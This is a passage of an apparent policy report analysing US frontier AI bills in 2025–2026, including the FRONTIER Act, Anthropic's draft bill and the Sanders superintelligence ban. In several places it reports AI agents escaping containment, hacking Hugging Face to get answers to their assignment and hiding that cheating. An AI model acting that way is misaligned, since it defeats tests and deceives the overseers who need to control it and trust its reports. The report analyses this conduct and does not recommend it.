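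AI safety groups joined the same campaign. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the moratorium could undo transparency requirements, rules for young people online, and protections for artists. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out the moratorium.

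By November, despite that vote, Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump demanded a single federal standard the same month, and in December he issued an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" one, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

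The safety groups came out of the campaign with a broad set of allies and a simple position against preemption. Many of those allies had little interest in catastrophic risk. A federal law that preempted state laws only on catastrophic risk might suit the Center for AI Safety, but it would not help a group that had joined to protect a state law on chatbots for children.

### The June 2026 draft

The next proposal did offer something in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a text published for comment before a bill is introduced. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called it "morally bankrupt". Bullock reports that Trahan was influenced by Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

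The frontier section began with duties borrowed from the states. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Some of that wording came almost verbatim from SB 53. The draft then went further than any state. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private evaluator, to check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

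Bullock argues that the draft's licensing of evaluators would address the weakness he sees in the Illinois law, where auditors can compete to be lenient. The Commerce Department could set rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards for audits, and it could revoke an evaluator's licence. But he also found that the draft let the government penalize a company for failing to hire an evaluator without clearly letting anyone penalize a company that hired one and ignored its advice.

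In return, for three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on the use of AI would still apply, as would general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits.

This is the clearest example of a trade among the AI bills. The bill in Congress kept the duties the advocates wanted largely intact and added a stronger audit, in exchange for giving up a set of state laws that some of the same advocates had just won.

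How much power the draft would have taken from states depends on what "development" covers. The draft defined it to include testing a model before release and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to test, before release, whether a new model encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The sponsors could say the law concerns children's use of a product, which the draft left to the states. A company could reply that the law regulates testing before deployment, which the draft barred states from regulating. Bullock thought the phrase "specifically regulating" was fairly narrow but had no precedent in earlier preemption laws, so nobody could say confidently how a court would read it.

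The sponsors themselves expected the draft to displace more than safety laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, names two California laws that the draft would displace. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would displace only in part, requires large AI companies to mark images, audio and video that their systems generate. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk, but artists care about both, so ARI had a point when it said the draft put protections for artists at stake. Its claim about children was weaker, since most state laws on children and AI concern how people use the products.

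### Who rejected the draft, and how

Opposition began before the text was public. On 21 May, Trahan had recently told a reporter that a deal could come within days. A coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption responded with a letter, published by Tech Oversight (2026), urging her to reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws. ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others also ran a petition in Massachusetts, which Encode said had gathered more than 3,800 signatures.

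ARI condemned the draft the day it came out. MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes Carson's complaint that it turned a floor set by the states into a "federal ceiling". Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter, organized with ARI's help, asking Congress to reject the preemption clause, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) from State Senator Michael Moore's office. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's state were among the critics.

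ARI had also launched advertisements against Trahan earlier that week. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, presents them as a way to get voters to call her office. A column in MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, described the two spots and put the cost at six figures. One cut from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to a claim that Trahan was siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a suicide and a school shooting linked to chatbots.

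Neither advertisement dealt with the draft's rules on catastrophic risk, which are close to what ARI works on. The column also noted that Carson had been much more careful in a Boston Globe article, where he granted that the draft "does not ban every state AI law" and that Trahan was right to want federal standards. Trahan answered that her draft made the toughest state laws national and let state attorneys general help enforce them in case the Trump administration did not.

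Other safety advocates opposed only part of the draft. In a Roll Call story syndicated by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but said Congress should not pass it as written. He wanted Congress to displace only the state laws that it replaced with federal ones. If the sponsors could show that the draft did no more than that, he expected an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral.

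Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who liked the draft, offers an explanation for the harsher response in *The Flood*. He thinks the leading groups bet that public concern about AI would keep rising, so that a later deal would be better than an early one. He thinks they had also committed themselves to the alliance against the moratorium, most of whose members would never trade preemption for a narrow safety law. If Leicht is right, the groups that signed the May letter were objecting more to this kind of bargain than to the draft's wording.

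### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte and Trahan kept negotiating. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four cosponsors from both parties. It kept the draft's frontier part and dropped the sections on schools, jobs and research. The comparison below uses the June summary from Obernolte's office and, for July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

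| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed evaluators | For developers with more than $500 million in revenue | For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Compliance audits | By the same evaluators | Every year, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
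| Stopping a dangerous model | Attorneys general can seek injunctions against violations | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
| Fines | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
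| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal AI law | No provision |

The preemption is now close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock asked for. The July summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets and preserves laws that protect minors. California's rule on training data would apparently survive. The emergency power is also new and goes beyond anything in the state laws.

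The sponsors also removed or narrowed some provisions. In June, Trahan's office had presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject, but by July the limit was gone. Fewer companies would have to let a licensed evaluator judge whether their safety measures were good enough. The whistleblower section was also gone. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, expressed puzzlement at this, noting that the act lets any member of the public report an incident in confidence but does not protect the job of an employee who does so. It called the June version of the section the draft's best-thought-out provision. Bullock disagreed with that praise, because the June text protected only people who reported violations of law, and a dangerous project may be legal.

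Several of the June critics became more favorable. Within a week, *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, had collected praise from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who called the bill meaningfully better than the draft and "very much a step in the right direction". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on audits of AI companies, said she'd had concerns about the draft but now considered the bill the strongest safety proposal to date. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Trahan's office chose which quotations to publish, but it included reservations. Calvin said important issues remained, and AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

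Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) changed its position less. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the improvements but objected to preemption's timing and lack of an end date. Preemption would begin at once, while the market for private evaluators would take years to set up. The act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and it could not issue licences until those rules were written. In the meantime, Illinois might be unable to enforce the audits it had just required, and no federal audit would exist. A clause delaying preemption until the first licences were issued would fix this, with little downside for companies that want one national standard.

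Carson also objects to the test that the act gives evaluators, which is whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it. A model that might help cure several cancers could pass even if many people would find its risk unacceptable, and the company would be the first to judge whether it passes. The emergency power reduces this worry, but only for dangers that are already present or impending.

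These groups went from fighting all or most of the draft to opposing parts of the act, and none endorsed it without conditions. Their objections had achieved a good deal in seven weeks, though events helped. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. So the critics can't take all the credit for the emergency power, though they had asked for narrower preemption for months.

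### The September letter to the Senate

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By September, the only recorded action on the bill was its referral to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

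On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with three demands (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, and federal law that would be a floor for states to build on. The signatories called this the minimum they would expect.

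All three sponsors of SB 1047 signed the letter, as did Bores. It argues that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Only a year earlier, Encode, one of the signatories, had sponsored SB 53, under which companies write their own safety frameworks. To justify the harder line, the letter cites a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped human oversight and several accounts from whistleblowers. Paul Berg moved the other way in the 1970s, dropping his support for regulating gene splicing as evidence of its safety accumulated. In both cases the advocates had a reason to change their minds, so a researcher can't attribute all of their disagreement with a bill to the legislators.

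The FRONTIER Act meets the second demand for the largest companies. It partly meets the first, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, though companies would still write the frameworks themselves. It does not meet the third. Bullock had predicted that narrow preemption would win over most of the safety community, and the July reactions supported his prediction, but the September letter asked for no preemption at all. Its signatories included Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, so the letter may have reflected what the whole alliance could agree on. Encode could have sincerely called the House bill a step forward in July and still signed the letter.

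### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest rejection by safety advocates came in October, when they opposed a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer that wants regulation. It gave SB 1047 cautious support after the August 2024 amendments and endorsed SB 53.

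Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or government standards. Bullock repeated his argument about Illinois, that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Weak audits would have worse consequences in a federal law, because Illinois leaves Congress and the other states free to pass stronger rules, whereas Anthropic's draft would displace the state rules.

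The two bills also differ in how the government could stop a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model in use at a large company has begun evading its developer's control and could soon kill many people.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If there is no time to give the company notice, the Secretary can suspend the model immediately on a preliminary finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

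Under Anthropic's draft the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report. But the Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge to do so, and show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the company, its users and the public. The company could keep running the model until the judge ruled.

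A mistaken order under the FRONTIER Act would lose a company some weeks of business, but a slow ruling under Anthropic's draft could do far more harm, and to other people. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving a model running. He also objected that the draft would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He thought this probably made dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

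Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut foreigners off from the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock, who wants more federal regulation, criticized that decision for giving the company no due process. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. But the FRONTIER Act would also protect developers, by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk and by guaranteeing a hearing.

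Hashim also criticizes the draft as rigid. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would displace state laws, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules, even though models change every few months. Purser replied that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

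Hashim, one of the critics, thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research. These provisions make Anthropic hard to classify, because a company that reluctantly endorses a weak rule to avoid a stricter one would be unlikely to volunteer new duties. But the draft's treatment of emergency powers is what one would expect from such a company.

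The draft had softer audits and a weaker emergency power than the FRONTIER Act, but would still have displaced state law in return. Yet no member of Congress had introduced it. The advocates were rejecting a rival proposal from within their own cause, much as James Hansen opposed cap and trade when other environmentalists supported it.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

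In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could intervene earlier than under the leaked October draft, which by Stanciuc's account concerned a model's release and use. Critics of that draft could reasonably count this as movement in their direction, though nobody has shown that their criticism caused it, and Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, before the leak. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

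### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the three state laws remain in place. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later. Like KOSA, the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

The advocates may get better terms next year. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican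 votes. Republicans have been asking for preemption since 2025.

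## What happens when AI regulation grows for reasons other than catastrophic risk?

The bills that divided AI safety advocates in 2026 addressed the danger those advocates had described, but much of the pressure to regulate AI comes from people with other complaints, such as lost jobs, children's attachment to chatbots, electricity prices and the power of technology companies. These people could supply the votes that a frontier law needs. They could also win laws that don't address catastrophic risk. Safety advocates have argued since 2025 about whether to join them.

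### Leicht's argument against a popular movement

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two of the earliest people to warn about AI, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. That month, Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* predicted that people with easier causes would take over any popular movement that such efforts created.

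Leicht argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its leaders by it, so a change of demand feels like betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many different grievances behind one demand, but nobody could transfer that support to another issue afterwards. AI safety advocates have to keep changing their demands because the right policy depends on technical facts that change, such as how close Chinese models are to American ones, or how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training. Leicht's example is a movement built around a pause on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a demand he thought would already be unworkable in 2025.

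Advocates also can't show their followers any progress, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still prove that they serve the same purpose. Some apparent victories in AI safety may even be setbacks, as when a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps using them internally.

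If a movement's leaders can't say what their followers should ask for next, other people will. Leicht expects that dislike of technology firms, along with worries about jobs, bias and the environment, would gradually set the movement's direction. He also thinks a movement built up by funders would discredit the support that already exists. He believes 99 senators voted against the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they thought the opposition to it was spontaneous.

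Leicht would prefer narrow organizations that each speak for a real constituency. He praises Encode for combining its youth advocacy with legislation on child abuse images, and Encode's support for the Take It Down Act fits that strategy.

The point about changing demands is stronger for numerical thresholds than for simpler requests. SB 1047's sponsors asked for outside audits in 2024, and 20 organizations asked the Senate for compulsory independent evaluations in September 2026. Ordinary people can understand the demand that someone other than the company test its AI, and advocates were still making it after two years of rapid technical change.

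### The argument for sharing control

The best reply starts with the failure of the alternative, in which advocates relied for years on private conversations among researchers, executives and officials. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, suggests that advocates may now have to "cede enough control of their narrative" to win broad support. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. If he is right, advocates who stay out to keep their cause pure would get nothing.

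John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but says advocates have to take "side roads". In a hypothetical Ohio family, the father is uneasy about his employer's new AI policies, a company is building a data center behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. They wouldn't go to a meeting about losing control of AI, but they might go to one about companies that change their lives without asking, and they might hear the argument about extinction there too.

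Sherman's own career also gives some support to Leicht's earlier warning that expert groups would suffer for the excesses of a movement's speakers. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

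McCoy's argument depends on allies continuing to support each other's causes when offered a deal. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) calls traditional AI safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI companies, and quotes Leicht's observation that labor and environmental groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies.

Just before the Senate vote on the 2025 moratorium, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state rules on child safety and on creators' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act. Under the deal, states could have protected children from chatbots but could not have enforced a law on catastrophic risk.

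The deal lasted about a day. The Institute for Law & AI published an analysis arguing that the exemption might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership. Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly pressed Blackburn's office as well, and she withdrew from the deal. The coalition survived because the exemption looked badly drafted, and a better one might have split it.

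### Which worries move the public

Polls support both sides. Transformer reports that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. An NBC News poll found that AI had a lower net rating (positive views minus negative ones) among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

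Protecting children from AI has strong public support. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites polls in which 90 percent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78 percent of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them.

These figures show what people worry about, which is only indirect evidence of why they support regulation. The American question offers a choice between children and companies' growth, and few people would choose growth. Nobody asked the same people to choose between a law on chatbots and a law on biological weapons. Existential risk's last place may also understate how much public worries overlap with the frontier bills, which count a large enough cyberattack as a catastrophe. The Seismic survey predates the summer of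 2026, when AI systems escaped their developers' control in several widely reported incidents.

### Rules for children's chatbots

In 2025 several families sued AI companies after their children died by suicide or harmed themselves following conversations with chatbots. Legislators moved quickly, and that October Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Operators must also tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and remind children every three hours to take a break. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced the same month, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages.

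None of these rules bears on catastrophic risk. A model could carry every required warning and still help someone make a pathogen.

Another California bill, AB 1064, came closest to a frontier safeguard. Its original version would have required companies to have their AI products audited for safety. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, compared this to crash-testing a car seat. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and Newsom vetoed it anyway, saying it could unintentionally ban minors from using the products at all.

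Supporters of the alliance hope that such audits would spread to other dangers. Some of the work would carry over, because audits of children's products and of frontier models both need rules on who may be an auditor, what access the company must give them, and what happens if a product fails. But the tests differ a good deal. To check a companion app, an auditor might pose as a lonely 13-year-old and read the replies. To find out whether a model could take over a company's network, the auditor would have to remove the model's safeguards, give it tools and let it work for days on isolated computers.

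So far, audits in the states have come from frontier AI legislation, as in Illinois, and not from child safety legislation. The hope that child safety would lead to them is still reasonable.

The safety advocates who commented on the chatbot rules mostly objected to their scope. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared a patchwork of laws that address different risks in different ways. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that treat risks to children as one part of a larger framework. ARI, by contrast, used deaths linked to chatbots in its advertising against Trahan's frontier draft.

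Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, goes further than Brundage. He argues that age checks fail because children lie, borrow adults' accounts or move to worse services, and that once a narrow rule exists, a company can blame the parents or the child for getting round it. Survey results from Australia's social media ban support his point about evasion. He also thinks companies favor such rules because they expect them to end the political pressure, and that this would waste the best chance to regulate how persuasive AI systems treat everyone. He would prefer that legislators set safety goals and license private bodies to make sure companies meet them, which is close to the licensed evaluators that later appeared in the FRONTIER Act.

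Some evidence supports his suspicion about companies. In spring 2026, some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. But their departures show that child safety groups can be as wary of AI companies as any AI safety advocate.

Two objections from other critics have nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous. The civil liberties complaint about age checks applies here too, and Newsom's veto was about children losing useful products.

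Congress offers better evidence for the alliance than the states do. According to a summary by Sen. Blackburn's office, one legislative package has a section on protecting children who use chatbots, followed by a section that sets up a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, including loss of control. The program has the same name as the one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The package combined a popular cause with a frontier proposal that had little chance of passing alone.

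The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a duty of care on AI developers that covers foreseeable harm to *users*. SB 1047's sponsors also wanted a duty of care, but theirs required reasonable care against mass casualties, whoever the victims were. If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack on a railway station, the people on the platform are not its users, so Blackburn's duty as summarized might not protect them. The act's full name also includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which suggests that advocates would again have to accept preemption.

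### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that comes close to Leicht's prediction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop new data center construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. According to Transformer, that law would have to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Nat Purser, who works on AI audits, called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced it, but his partner on the bill, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, did not.

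Six months later Sanders moved toward the safety advocates. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill almost entirely about loss of control. During those six months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped containment in a safety exercise, broken into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders had also visited MIRI's offices in February to talk to Yudkowsky and Soares.

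The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two main parts, a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

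The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

The sponsors chose the same threshold that Leicht had used as his example of an outdated demand. It is weak because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 7 × 10²⁴ next year and fall below the threshold with the same abilities. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ had the same flaw.

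A pause that ends when a department is ready also depends on the president who has to staff that department. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or appoint people who would write weak rules and end it.

### Would the act outlaw today's AI?

The hardest dispute is about a third category. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that existing systems already qualify by the sponsors' own account.

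The comparison below covers five of the traits. It draws on Reason, Axios, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the sponsors' announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Listed trait | Evidence that existing systems have it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The sponsors say that today's models can automate research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help |
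| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Deceiving humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors point to AI's recent use in creating new viruses, which is suggestive but is not weapons design |
| Modifying its own functions | The sponsors' announcement gives no example |

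Reason is right about the wording. "Deceive" alone could cover most chatbots, since researchers have repeatedly caught them misleading users. "Possess" would cover a university laboratory that had downloaded a model to study deception. This is also a safety objection, because researchers often train small models to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception.

This does not necessarily refute the bill. Sanders argues that companies have already lost control of what they are building, and someone who agrees may want the law to cover existing systems. The sponsors also say that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they seem to expect companies to repair some systems rather than scrap them. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. It is hard to see which leading models his list would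 exempt.

Safety advocates had proposed handling the same traits through safety frameworks, which laws such as SB 53 require. Under these frameworks, a finding that a model could help design a weapon leads to tighter security and better filters. The bill would instead make that model illegal, so by the advocates' standard it is a case of widening.

The act drifts much less from another early request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed an open letter in autumn 2025 calling for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported building it. The act's ban has no such end point, but its basic mechanism is what the signatories asked for.

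The reactions followed that division. Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself (Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes parallel bills in Britain and the United States.

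Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such a deal. This objection can be about safety, since a pause that slowed only American companies might give the lead to developers with fewer safeguards. It also serves American companies' interests. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause could take effect before any were reached.

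Reason also objects to prison for reckless violations and to the creation of a cabinet department. These are civil liberties and small-government objections, and a safety advocate could share them and still want a ban.

The act was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. Sanders's original bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill could set a measurable limit, such as how much of a company's research its own models may do. Advocates would then have to agree on a number, and Leicht would expect it to be out of date within a year or two.

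### Control by executive action

The federal government restricted frontier models in 2026 without any new law. A June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

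On paper, this let officials examine a model before its public release and stop one quickly. Safety advocates had wanted both powers, and SB 53 provides for neither.

The resemblance is limited because export controls govern who may receive a technology. The order affected American users only because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. If the company had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American who wanted help with a pathogen could have kept using them. The order also would not stop the company's American staff from running the models internally, where a loss of control might well begin.

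Safety advocates had also asked for published standards and outside evaluators, so that a decision to stop a model would rest on evidence others could check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that wanted to know whether the government would block its next model could read the requirements and ask its licensed evaluator. If the Commerce Department suspended the model, the developer could demand a hearing. In June 2026, a developer could hand over its model 30 days early and still receive an order it had no way to anticipate.

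The best-documented objection from within the safety community is Bullock's, that Anthropic got no due process. This objection is about fairness and would hold even if the models had been dangerous. Anthropic's loss of nearly three weeks of sales is a commercial objection. A safety objection is that nobody outside the government and the company could tell whether the models were any safer on 1 July than on 12 June. If they were dangerous, 19 days may have been too short, and if they weren't, the department lost credibility by raising a false alarm.

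An advocate might still prefer this power to none. Congress had passed nothing, and the episode showed that officials could take a leading model off the market in a day. It also gave the companies a reason to want a statute.

But a power that depends on the president's priorities can disappear as fast as it came, or be used for another purpose. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he has resisted calls for more oversight. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Advocates who want to compare the framework with their own proposals can see only what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI.

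## When is it reasonable to oppose a bill that has drifted?

Advocates who turn down a frontier bill are left with the rules already in place. Under those rules, the Commerce Department has been able since June 2026 to force a model off the market without published standards. A bill can drift far from the advocates' first proposal and still be much better than the existing rules, so the drift doesn't settle whether they should oppose it.

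### The case for taking the bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Peter Salib (2025) asked why people who think AI could kill thousands keep opposing the few bills aimed at that danger. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and the legal writer Kevin Frazier had published an article against it. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047. They complained that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, that state enforcers lacked money, and that small companies would bear more of the burden than large ones.

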